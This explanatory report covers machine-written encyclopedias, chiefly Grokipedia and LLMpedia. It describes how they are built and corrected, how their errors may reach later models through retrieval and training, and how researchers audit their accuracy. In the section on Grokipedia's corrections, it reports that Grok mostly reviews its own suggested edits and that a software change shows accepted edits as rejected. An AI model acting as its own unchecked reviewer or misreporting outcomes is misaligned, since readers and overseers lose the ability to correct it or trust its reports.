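# Machine-generated reference works and their feedback into AI training data

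## What machine-generated reference works are and how models come to read them

A machine-generated reference work is an encyclopedia or knowledge base whose entries come mainly from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-documented example is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. It had about six million entries by the summer of 2026. Chatbots look up entries in such works while answering questions, and the companies that build language models collect web text in bulk to train new ones. A mistake or political slant in an entry can therefore reach a later model, which may then write more entries. It is not yet known whether this loop makes later models less reliable, and if so, by which route.

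### How a model comes to state a fact

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. Later stages train the model to follow instructions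 and hold a conversation, but most of its factual knowledge comes from pretraining.

That formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence changes the model's weights by the same rule as a true one. What the model ends up stating depends largely on how often each version of a claim appears, in what contexts, and how much other text contradicts it.

A model's parametric memory is whatever it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. The weights don't record which pages a fact came from, and they stop changing when training ends. In retrieval, software around the model sends a query to a search engine, fetches some documents and adds their text to the model's input before the model writes its answer. An answer engine is a chatbot or search feature that uses retrieval and cites the web pages it used.

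An error on a web page affects an answer only if a search returns that page, and the effect ends when someone corrects the page or the search engine stops listing it. An error in parametric memory, by contrast, stays until the developers retrain or replace the model. A model with retrieved pages in its input can still fill gaps from memory, and readers often cannot tell which sentences came from the pages and which from memory.

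### Why encyclopedias count for more than their size

Encyclopedias are a small part of the web, but developers value them as training data. Their text is clean, with full sentences, a standard layout and little advertising or chatter. It is also dense with facts, many of them about villages, minor officials and obscure species that few other pages describe. Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and reuse its articles if they give credit, so a developer can download the whole encyclopedia at once.

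Developers have also given Wikipedia extra weight in training. If a training run covers N tokens and a source of n tokens makes up a share w of the run, the model trains on each page of that source about wN/n times. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion tokens. Wikipedia, at about 3 billion tokens, got a 3 per cent share, while a filtered crawl of the web, at 410 billion tokens, got 60 per cent. GPT-3 therefore trained on the average Wikipedia page about three times and the average crawled page less than half a time. Most leading developers no longer publish such mixes, so outsiders have to guess what weight any encyclopedia carries today.

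Few dispute that language models depend on Wikipedia. Patrick Gildersleve, a lecturer in communications and AI at the University of Exeter, wrote that they depend heavily on the reliable open information in Wikipedia and similar projects (Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*). The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, went further, telling NPR in a statement that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist" (Michigan Public (2025)). The foundation has an interest in making that point, and neither it nor Gildersleve quantified the dependence. But the foundation was plainly right about Grokipedia, since much of the site began as Wikipedia text.

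### The loop

In November 2026 Bill Adair, who teaches journalism at Duke University, described finding a Grokipedia entry that wrongly credited him with 19 years in minor league baseball and a short spell managing the Chicago White Sox. Adair (2026) explained in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grok, xAI's language model, had merged him with another Bill Adair, who died in 2002.

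Suppose nobody corrects the entry. A sports site adds Adair to a list of journalists who once played professionally, so two pages now contain the claim. Someone asks an answer engine about Adair, and it finds one of those pages, repeats the claim about the baseball career, and links to the page. Meanwhile, a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, stores both pages, and they pass a developer's filters into a training set. The next model may then repeat the claim without a search. If somebody uses that model to write encyclopedia entries, the error can return to a reference work.

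The Grokipedia entry is real, but the rest of this example is hypothetical, and any step can fail. Perhaps no one copies the entry, the search engine ranks Wikipedia's accurate article higher, a filter removes the page, or the many correct biographies of Adair outweigh it in training. A claim is no more likely to complete every step than to complete the least likely one, which is a reason to examine the steps separately before drawing conclusions about the whole.

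Retrieval is the fast route because the model needs no retraining. An entry can reach users within days, as soon as a search engine has indexed it. Outsiders can also count the links that answer engines display. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite a count published in March 2026 by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, which found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, some seventy times as many.

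That is a small share, but more than some observers expected. In November 2025 Gildersleve thought that people outside Musk's products would rarely come across the site, partly because competing technology companies had little reason to promote a rival. Four months later, those competitors' answer engines were linking to it.

Programs may also account for much of Grokipedia's readership. The site's page counter shows more than 83 million views for its entry on Barack Obama since launch, while the analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the entire site in June 2026. DiResta and Robertson report both figures without reconciling them. Automated requests or a faulty counter could plausibly explain the gap.

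Training is the slow route, because a claim has to wait for a crawler, survive the filters and then sit in a data set until a developer trains a new model, which can take months or longer. Musk proposed using this route deliberately before Grokipedia existed. In June 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), he wrote that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then "retrain on that". His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage. The post is evidence of his intention, but it does not establish that xAI has trained any later Grok on Grokipedia. Counts of chatbot citations cannot settle that question either, because they measure only retrieval.

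Other developers can end up with the text without such a plan. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 99.8 per cent of the launch version within three days of its release and posted the articles online as a data set that anyone can download. Hilotin, in *Grokipedia launch*, quoted a description of the site as open to the public "with no limits on use", but the licence terms for most entries permit non-commercial and research use and make commercial use subject to xAI's own rules.

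The two routes can also feed each other. People post chatbot answers on forums and blogs, where crawlers collect them, so a claim that a chatbot retrieved from one website can enter a training set attributed to another source. The distinction still matters for any remedy. An answer engine's operator can quickly block a website, but that doesn't remove the claim from a model whose weights already hold it. Model collapse, the degradation that researchers have studied in models trained on the output of earlier models, concerns only the training route.

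### Program-written articles and partisan encyclopedias

Programs were writing encyclopedia articles long before language models could. Volunteers have run bots, small programs for repetitive jobs, on Wikipedia since 2002, and some turn database rows into short articles in a fixed format. The Swedish editor Sverker Johansson built the most productive of these, Lsjbot, which wrote mainly about living organisms and geographical features. When the Swedish Wikipedia passed a million articles in June 2013, Lsjbot had created 454,000 of them. By January 2019 it had created 9.5 million articles across all languages, about two-thirds of them in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

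The Cebuano Wikipedia now has about 6.1 million articles, roughly as many as Grokipedia, and 245 active users. The Swedish Wikipedia community eventually turned against mass creation, and Lsjbot stopped adding articles there. Lsjbot's output already posed a small version of the present problem, because a developer who uses the Cebuano Wikipedia as a sample of how people write Cebuano is mostly using the output of one man's program. But Lsjbot contains no language model, so it could not compose an argument or leave out an awkward episode in a politician's career. It could repeat errors from its database, though the usual complaint was that its articles were dull.

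Earlier partisan encyclopedias were made by people. Conservapedia opened in 2006 as a conservative answer to Wikipedia. Two projects launched in 2023 adapt Wikipedia's own text, which its free licence allows. Ruwiki adapts the Russian Wikipedia to the Russian government's policies, and Qiuwen Baike adapts the Chinese Wikipedia to the Chinese government's. Gildersleve groups Grokipedia with these projects and with challengers that had no political programme, such as Microsoft's Encarta and Google's Knol, and judges that their success varied and was usually limited or local.

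A shortage of labour held back all of the partisan projects. Copying Wikipedia takes almost no work, but volunteers then have to change whatever they object to, article by article. Lsjbot had shown that a program could produce articles in large numbers, but only from facts already in a table. A language model can also rewrite existing articles, on any subject and at a scale that no group of sympathetic volunteers has matched.

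### Grokipedia

Musk had complained for years that Wikipedia leaned left. At an *All-In* podcast conference in September 2025, David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, suggested publishing Grok's knowledge base as a replacement called Grokipedia. The site opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries. Musk's stated goal, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis, was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", and he called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda".

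PolitiFact reported that Musk said on the same podcast, a few days after the launch, that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using whatever else was publicly available on the internet to fix mistakes and add context.

Grokipedia's launch version fits that description. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 56 per cent of the entries they collected carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. The entries were concentrated on popular topics. At launch, Grokipedia had only about 12 per cent as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles drew roughly 69 per cent of that site's page views in October 2025.

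It then grew nearly sevenfold in under a year, and its text went through a rewrite and a long standstill.

| Date | State of Grokipedia |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2025 | Version 0.1 opens with 885,279 entries |
| 21 November 2025 | Version 0.2 appears; Grok reviews readers' suggestions and makes the changes it approves |
| Early 2026 | The site passes 5.6 million entries |
| 14 March 2026 | Grok apparently rewrites entries across the site |
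| 24 April 2026 | Editing stops |
| August 2026 | The landing page gives over 6 million entries, the site map 5.9 million |
| Late September 2026 | Updates resume; version 0.3 follows on 30 September |

The name therefore covers several different bodies of text. A study from October 2025 describes fewer than a million entries, over half of them adapted from Wikipedia with acknowledgement. An answer engine that retrieved an entry in July 2026 drew on a collection almost seven times as large, which neither people nor machines had updated since April.

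## How machine-written encyclopedias are written and corrected

A language model can produce an encyclopedia entry by rewriting an existing one, by writing from retrieved documents, or by relying only on what it learned in training. The method determines where errors can come from. A rewritten entry keeps the original's mistakes, and an entry based on retrieved documents can repeat theirs. When the model writes from memory, mistakes come from its training data or from filling gaps with plausible details. Real systems mix these methods, and Grokipedia appears to have used both rewriting and retrieval.

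### Rewriting Wikipedia

To rewrite an encyclopedia, a program gives a model an existing article and instructions for changing it, and the model returns a revised text. Musk said Grokipedia's launch version was made this way. At launch, 56 per cent of entries carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. Those entries also displayed a log of Grok's edits to Wikipedia's text, while the others had no log. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspected that xAI had used different prompts for the two groups.

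They measured how far each group had moved from Wikipedia by using embeddings. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its training pushes passages with similar meanings towards similar vectors, even if the wording differs. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

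Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

Triedman and Mantzarlis split each article into 250-token chunks, overlapping by 100 tokens, and ran them through EmbeddingGemma, a small embedding model from Google. They compared every chunk of a Wikipedia article with every chunk of the matching Grokipedia entry and kept the closest pairs, so a paragraph that Grok had merely moved still counted as a match. Average similarity per article was 0.90 for entries with the Wikipedia notice and 0.77 for the rest. Similarity was highest in the introductions and fell steadily down the page.

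The 0.90 is easy to interpret because it fits the notice on the page, but the 0.77 is harder. Any two competent articles about a power station will mention the same town, owner and fuel, so even unrelated authors would score well above zero. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) provides a rough baseline. For that paper, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote 1,000 articles without looking anything up, and these were compared with the Grokipedia entries on the same subjects as they stood on 24 February 2026. Embedding similarity to Wikipedia was 0.77 for GPT-5-mini's articles and 0.81 for Grokipedia's. The paper used a different embedding model, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the launch figures, and GPT-5-mini has almost certainly trained on Wikipedia. Still, the gap is small enough to show that embeddings are poor at distinguishing copying from coverage of the same subject.

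Counting words works better. One measure, TF-IDF, weights each word in an article by its number of occurrences times log(N/n), where N is the number of articles in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Sharing a rare word therefore makes two articles score as much more similar than sharing a common word such as "the", which has almost no weight. The cosine similarity between these lists of weights was 0.49 for Grokipedia and Wikipedia, against 0.26 for the articles written from memory. Grokipedia's overlap with Wikipedia in three-word sequences was also about three times as high. Neither score measures accuracy, and changing a date of birth from 1920 to 1850 would barely affect either one.

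Wikipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal contained the error "Commissioned on 1996", and so did Grokipedia's, which carried no notice crediting Wikipedia. This shared error is the best single piece of evidence for copying. The 56 per cent is therefore a minimum for the share of launch entries that came from Wikipedia. Grok also almost never cited Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 445 citations of Wikimedia sites in the whole launch version, about one in every 100,000 citations. Jason Koebler of the technology site 404 Media noticed Grokipedia pages that included the words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", apparently a fragment of the model's working notes. That would fit an instruction not to cite Wikipedia, but xAI has not published an explanation of how Grok writes entries.

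Rewriting sometimes helped readers. Wikipedia's article on the Canadian actress Ellen David listed her films in one very long sentence, and Grok turned the list into a summary and a table. More often, rewriting made articles longer. Among the launch entries without the notice, the median outline was 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's.

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles drawn from the 20,000 most-edited pages of the English Wikipedia and found a similar split among these more prominent subjects. One group of Grokipedia articles stayed close to Wikipedia in meaning and style, and another diverged sharply. Overall, the Grokipedia articles were much longer and had fewer references per word. Yasseri and Mohammadi first posted the study three days after the launch and last revised it in April 2026.

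### Retrieving, outlining and writing

Rewriting works only where an article already exists. For new subjects, a program can search for documents, then have the model plan and write an article from them. The best-known research system of this kind is STORM, which Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2024.

STORM first retrieves the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics. The model uses them to list several points of view on the new topic. For a new railway station, these might be the views of an engineer, a commuter and a local historian. The model then simulates an interview from each point of view, generating both a writer's questions and an expert's answers. To answer a question, the model turns it into search queries, and the program discards results from sites that fail rules based on Wikipedia's guidance on reliable sources. The model then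 generates an answer from the remaining pages, and the writer's next question builds on that answer.

After the interviews, the model drafts an outline from memory and revises it using the interview answers. It then writes the article one section at a time. For each section, the program uses embeddings to find the collected passages closest in meaning to the section's headings, and the model writes from those passages and cites them. A last pass removes repetition and adds an introduction.

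Shao and colleagues tested STORM on topics whose Wikipedia articles were newer than the model's training data, so that it could not recite them. Experienced Wikipedia editors found STORM's articles better organised and broader than those of a simpler search-and-write system. But they also found that the articles repeated the slant of web sources and connected unrelated facts. Citations don't prevent the second problem, because two facts can each have a good source while the link between them has none.

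WikiCrow, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse in San Francisco, applies the same idea to a narrower field. It writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes from scientific papers instead of web pages. It sends separate requests about a gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance to PaperQA2, FutureHouse's program for answering questions from the scientific literature. PaperQA2 searches for papers, splits them into passages, retrieves the passages closest to the question, and has a model summarise each one and score its relevance. It can also follow citations from one paper to another. A model then writes an answer from the best summaries, and WikiCrow assembles the answers into an article. In 2024 this cost FutureHouse about $4.50 an article.

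The sources such a system retrieves from matter as much as how it writes. WikiCrow draws on papers, which at least have named authors and usually some review behind them, while Grok searches the open web. According to Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, Grok can find text there faster than Wikipedia's human editors, but it relies on sources that are openly available on the web or widely described there. Its references include commercial sites tuned for search engines, apparent content farms and personal blogs, as well as traditional news media. Some of that material is probably machine-written already. If so, one model's error can enter another model's encyclopedia through a search, with no training involved.

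### Writing from parametric memory

Researchers have also built large knowledge bases by questioning a model without giving it any documents. GPTKB, which Yujia Hu, Simon Razniewski and colleagues published in 2025, stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, born in, Everett). The program that built it asked the model for triples about one subject, picked out the objects that were named entities, and then asked about each of those. Starting from a single name, it collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects.

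Triples are easy to count and search, but they leave little room for context or doubt, and people rarely read them. Saeed and Razniewski therefore created LLMpedia, which uses the same kind of expansion to produce articles. They built it to inspect what models know, not to serve as a public reference work. It contains about a million articles by GPT-5-mini and about 120,000 each by two models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and a version of DeepSeek-V3. All runs took place between January and March 2026. Because Saeed and Razniewski released the prompts, articles and code, LLMpedia is the clearest available example of how a program turns one name into an encyclopedia.

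That name was again Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. The starting point seems to matter little. Saeed and Razniewski cite earlier experiments in which changing it altered the result about as much as rerunning the program unchanged.

The program first prompts the model for six or seven section headings that suit the subject. For Bush, one set included "Early Life and Education", "Wartime Science Leadership and the OSRD" and "National Science Foundation". A second prompt has the model write an article under exactly those headings, in Wikipedia's markup. The default target is 716 words, the average length of a Wikipedia article, though GPT-5-mini's articles averaged 885 in the part of the run that Saeed and Razniewski compared with the other models.

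As it writes, the model marks names as links, about 70 per article. The article on Bush linked to Tufts University, the Second World War and the word "engineer", among others. The program extracts these links and has to decide which should become new articles.

The system first removes capitals and punctuation from each name, which reduces "U.S." and "US" to the same key, and discards any name whose key is already in the collection. It then asks the model which of the remaining names deserve an article. "Engineer" fails because general words tend to produce thin articles that link back to one another, while "Office of Scientific Research and Development" passes. A name that fails can come up again in another article.

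The program keeps an embedding of every subject it has accepted so that it can catch duplicates that spelling rules miss, such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". When the cosine similarity between a new name and an old one exceeds 0.90, the model compares roughly the first 30 words of each subject's introduction, along with the context of the article that proposed the name. If the model judges that both names refer to the same thing, the program merges them. It merged 1,814 alternative names into the entry for the University of Oxford this way. Most of the merged names that Saeed and Razniewski checked by hand were correct.

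The remaining names join the back of a queue, and the program takes the next subject from the front. It therefore finishes every subject one link away from Bush before it starts on those two links away, a procedure called breadth-first search. GPT-5-mini's run had 58 subjects at one link from Bush, 2,344 at two, 40,923 at three, 321,319 at four and 507,940 at five. It stopped partway through the subjects at six links.

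| Stage of GPT-5-mini's run | Number left | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Link mentions in 1,008,947 articles | 70,165,356 | |
| Candidate names entering the checks | 12,479,792 | 17.8% |
| Names not already in the collection | 2,293,089 | 18.4% |
| Names the model judged worth an article | 1,654,284 | 72.1% |
| Names left after the check for duplicates | 1,120,843 | 67.8% |
| New subjects in the queue | 1,063,929 | 94.9% |

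The small loss in the last row happened when parallel parts of the program accepted the same name at the same moment and only one could add it.

The program probably never examined most of the 58 million link mentions that disappear in the first and largest drop, because the run ended before it had processed the links in most of its articles. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the drop to the merging of repeated links within articles, but their other figures suggest that the early end was the main cause. The program processed the links in 174,100 articles, or 17.3 per cent, and almost exactly the same share of link mentions reached the second row. The shares are also close for Llama (43.8 per cent of articles and 44.1 per cent of links) and DeepSeek (29.5 and 30.8 per cent). Only 1.5 per cent of all link mentions became new subjects, mostly because of when the run stopped. Among the names that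 entered the checks, 8.5 per cent became new subjects, so GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia could have grown a good deal larger.

Saeed and Razniewski paid about $3,500 for all of their project's calls to commercial models, including side experiments and fact-checking but excluding the computers on which they ran Llama and DeepSeek themselves. They considered having GPT-5-mini write a fact sheet before each article, which made the articles slightly more accurate but would have added about a third to the cost of generation, or $850 per million articles. That implies a base cost of around $2,600 per million, or a quarter of a cent each. WikiCrow's articles cost more than a thousand times as much, partly because it had to find and read papers and partly because models were more expensive in 2024. A small university group can now produce more entries than Grokipedia had at launch, so money no longer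 limits who can make such a work.

### Wrong names and invented subjects

LLMpedia has a known weakness in that it can mistake two subjects with the same name for one. If one article links to Dresden in Germany and another links to an American town called Dresden, and both write only "Dresden", the two names reduce to the same key. The program treats the second as a repeat of the first without comparing the two places, so one of them has no article.

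Grokipedia made a similar mistake with Bill Adair, and also the opposite one. It merged him with his baseball namesake in one entry, and Adair found a second entry about himself. Nobody outside xAI knows how Grokipedia matches names to people, but any program that builds an encyclopedia has to do this millions of times, and obscure people are the hardest to match because so little text distinguishes them.

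Unlike rewriting, writing from memory also carries the risk that a model will link to something that doesn't exist and the program will then prompt it to write an article on that subject. LLMpedia's public site displays a warning about this. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) explain in *LLMPEDIA*, their guide to the site, that a page's presence there is no evidence that its subject is real. Readers often can't check on Wikipedia, since about 43 per cent of the subjects in a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles had no article there.

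The choice of model also affects which subjects get an article. Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of the three models, which had all started from Bush, and found that only 7.3 per cent of the combined list appeared in all three. Early differences in links led the models down different paths. For example, GPT-5-mini reached the Association for Computational Linguistics through the American Educational Research Association, while Llama reached it through the computer scientist Calvin Mooers.

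Readers can see those paths because every LLMpedia page names the article that first proposed its subject, and many also give the number of links that passed each check. No document influenced the writing, so any false claim on the page must come from the model. With Grokipedia, an outsider usually can't tell whether Grok copied an error from Wikipedia or another web page, or made it up.

### How Grokipedia corrects itself

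LLMpedia is a snapshot, so its errors are not corrected. Grokipedia is presented as a living encyclopedia, so it needs a way to correct them. Readers cannot edit entries directly, but since version 0.2, released in November 2025, logged-in readers can select a passage, describe a change and send it to Grok. A suggestion is marked "in review" until Grok approves or rejects it, and an approved suggestion is marked "implemented" once the change is in the text. Each entry has a public log of these suggestions and their outcomes.

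To correct a Grokipedia entry, a reader proposes a change to the chatbot Grok, cites sources and tries to persuade it. An experienced Wikipedia editor who uses the pseudonym Belmont had submitted more than 100 suggestions by the time she described this process to the journalist Charlie Savage. As Savage (2026) recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, she once asked Grok to read his blog post listing errors in an article, confirm that he was right and make any necessary corrections, which left the fact-checking to the same model that maintains the article.

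In the first months, the system took a median of about three minutes to decide on a suggestion, according to data that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gathered from the site's live feed of edits.

The Tow Center also found that Grok was increasingly reviewing its own suggestions. These rose sharply in December 2025 and eventually made up more than three-quarters of the total, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Many appeared to come from trending topics or daily news on X, Musk's social network. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of those from people.

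A one-third rejection rate suggests that the review was more than a formality. Grok proposed adding to the entry on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the edit because it would give too much space to a minor personal conflict. Rejections show that the model's two answers can differ, but not that the second is better informed. A reviewer with the same training and much the same sources as the writer can easily miss the same things. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

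### The March rewrite and the April freeze

DiResta and Robertson wrote the most detailed study of the edit system. In the summer of 2026, one of them noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. It stayed in review, as did similar suggestions that other readers had sent since the day after the 12 June sale.

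They then looked at popular pages, where activity was most likely. Grokipedia has no ranking of its entries, so they typed the 10,000 most common words from its titles into the search box, which suggests the most-viewed pages containing each word. This gave them more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggested edits.

None of those suggestions had received a decision in the previous three months. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on 24 April, the day readers submitted them, and nothing since. Suggestions had stalled on the largest political entries from both American parties and on the entry for a second-division football club, so a ban on particular topics was an unlikely explanation. A flood of spam also seemed unlikely. About 97 per cent of the suggestions were tagged as updates to information, and before the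 freeze Grok had approved or implemented 76.5 per cent of suggestions with that tag. However, the tag shows only the type of change proposed, not whether it was correct. The Tow Center had found vandalism and attempts at political slanting in the same logs, alongside real corrections.

Grok's own accounts, which had made 57.8 per cent of all the suggestions in the sample, stopped submitting between March and the middle of April. Decisions on everyone's suggestions stopped around 24 April. People kept sending corrections, at an average of 216 a week, and 13,002 were waiting by August. If both figures cover the same pages, only about 3,000 of these arrived after decisions stopped, so the review process may have been failing for some time before then.

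DiResta and Robertson also checked whether xAI was still changing articles while the queue was broken. They found about 480 pages that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, had saved both before and after 24 April. The main text had not changed on any of them. If 0.6 per cent of all entries had changed, a random sample of 480 would have had about a 1 in 18 chance of including none of the changed entries. The archived pages were not a random sample, and the check could have missed changes to a few thousand obscure entries, but it would have detected a general revision.

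The same investigation found that the apparent rewrite of 14 March also made the edit log misleading for anyone studying the site. The log ties each suggestion to the passage the reader had selected, and many of those passages no longer existed after the rewrite. Grok had accepted some of these suggestions, but the software changed their status to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive lists ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article.

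Anyone who calculates Grok's approval rate from today's log will therefore get too low a figure, and readers whose corrections succeeded may believe they failed. The public feed that the Tow Center had used was working on 12 January but returned an error by 5 March, so without the Tow Center's copy, outsiders would have had little chance of spotting the relabelling.

The freeze also showed how few people were suggesting corrections. Thirteen users had made 42.6 per cent of all human suggestions in the sample, and the most active had submitted over 8,000 across 4,000 pages. One frequent contributor wrote that a member of xAI's team had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would be fixed. DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether the company was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

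### The restart

At the end of September 2026, Grok was again checking some Grokipedia entries and processing readers' suggestions, according to CHIP Online's Turkish report *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Монахова wrote in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, for the Russian business site RB.RU, that Grok had already gone through the pages on Barack Obama and Elon Musk.

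Version 0.3 followed within days. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese report, lists only changes to the interface: a new logo and new designs for the home page and the page of live edits. A new version number doesn't necessarily mean new articles, and the large rewrite in March came without a new version number. For research on Grokipedia, the date on which someone collected the text is a better guide than the version. Restarting the edits did not quickly clear the accumulated errors. Adair found the articles often out of date in November, more than a month after the restart.

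### What Wikipedia's edit history adds

Wikipedia also contains errors, some of which last for years, and a volunteer may take far longer than three minutes to answer a complaint. The difference is that Wikipedia keeps a public history of each article. Every saved change adds a dated revision with the account name and usually a short explanation. Anyone can compare two revisions line by line, restore an earlier one or download the history in bulk. Editors argue over the text on a public talk page beside the article. Administrators can hide revisions, for example if they contain libel, but ordinary rewriting leaves the old versions in place.

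A reader who disagrees with an article can use that talk page to present evidence to other people and appeal if they reject it. On Grokipedia, "you're talking to a bot", DiResta wrote in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, and it isn't clear whether the bot processes what readers send. DiResta had a personal stake, because she had found false claims about her former research team in her Grokipedia entry. But the frozen queue later supported her criticism, since nothing reviewed readers' submissions for five months.

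Wikipedia's public edit history also helps researchers trace errors. If a false claim in a chatbot's answer came from Wikipedia, a researcher can find the minute it entered the article, the account that added it and when someone removed it, then check whether other websites published it before or after. Even the pro-government Ruwiki runs on Wikipedia's software, and earlier researchers could follow its individual edits. Grokipedia does not run on that software, so Triedman and Mantzarlis had to estimate its changes from embeddings. For most of its six million entries, the only evidence of earlier versions is the copies that outsiders saved.

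## How accurate the entries are

Researchers mostly measure the accuracy of long machine-written articles with a claim-level audit, in which they split an article into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time, and compare each with outside evidence. This lets them distinguish an article with one wrong date from one that invents a career, which a single verdict on the whole article might not. Sewon Min and colleagues popularised the method in 2023 with FActScore, which scores a text by the share of its claims that a trusted source supports.

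### Checking an article claim by claim

Saeed and Razniewski ran such an audit on LLMpedia, the encyclopedia they had language models write from memory. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, extracts up to ten claims from an article. Each claim must name the subject and state one fact, without opinion or hedging. A program then searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's wording can't bias the search towards pages that support it. It fetches either the subject's Wikipedia article or up to three pages from elsewhere on the web, favouring a list of 133 sites that includes Britannica, government agencies, scientific journals and news organisations. GPT-4.1-nano then compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient.

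The judge should label a claim "refuted" only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it. If an article says that a school opened in 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence mentions only the school's address, the right label is "insufficient". FActScore has only two labels, so it puts both cases in the same class.

For an article with N claims, let n_s be the number that the evidence supports, n_r the number it refutes and n_u the number it leaves unsettled. Then:

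true rate = n_s / N

false rate = n_r / N

unverifiable rate = n_u / N

precision = n_s / (n_s + n_r)

In a hypothetical entry about a bridge engineer, the evidence supports seven of ten claims, including her birthplace and her degree. It contradicts one, the year she founded her firm, and doesn't cover the other two, a childhood illness and a prize. The true rate is 70 per cent, the false rate 10 per cent and the unverifiable rate 20 per cent. Precision is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. A researcher then finds her obituary, which confirms the illness but names her sister as the prize winner. The entry hasn't changed, but its true rate rises to 80 per cent, its false rate rises to 20 per cent and its precision falls to 80 per cent.

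Precision can also be very high for an article that is almost impossible to check. An article with one supported claim and nine unsettled ones has a precision of 100 per cent.

### What GPT-5-mini writes from memory

Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 articles at random from the million or so that GPT-5-mini had written. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. For the articles on those subjects, the average true rate was 68.4 per cent, the false rate 1.2 per cent and the unverifiable rate 30.5 per cent.

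The paper contrasts the 68.4 per cent with the scores above 90 per cent that leading models get on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and concludes that such tests overstate how reliable models are in long texts. The comparison is shaky because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, whereas almost all of the claims that did not pass here were ones the judge could neither confirm nor refute.

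The true rate fell steadily with distance from Vannevar Bush, the subject from which the encyclopedia grew:

| Links from Bush | Articles checked | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

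The 94.0 per cent comes from only ten articles, so it could easily be off by several percentage points. Bush's own article did worse, with seven claims supported and three unsettled. But the decline from two links to six is large and regular, and the false rate barely changes.

Saeed and Razniewski argue that GPT-5-mini makes no more false claims about obscure subjects than about famous ones, but that Wikipedia has less information to check them against. Wikipedia had articles on 92 per cent of the sampled subjects at two links but only 51 per cent at six. However, the rates in the table include only subjects with a Wikipedia article, so the missing articles cannot have raised the unverifiable rate directly. The table would look the same whether Wikipedia's articles on obscure subjects are shorter and leave more claims unaddressed, or GPT-5-mini invents more when it has less information.

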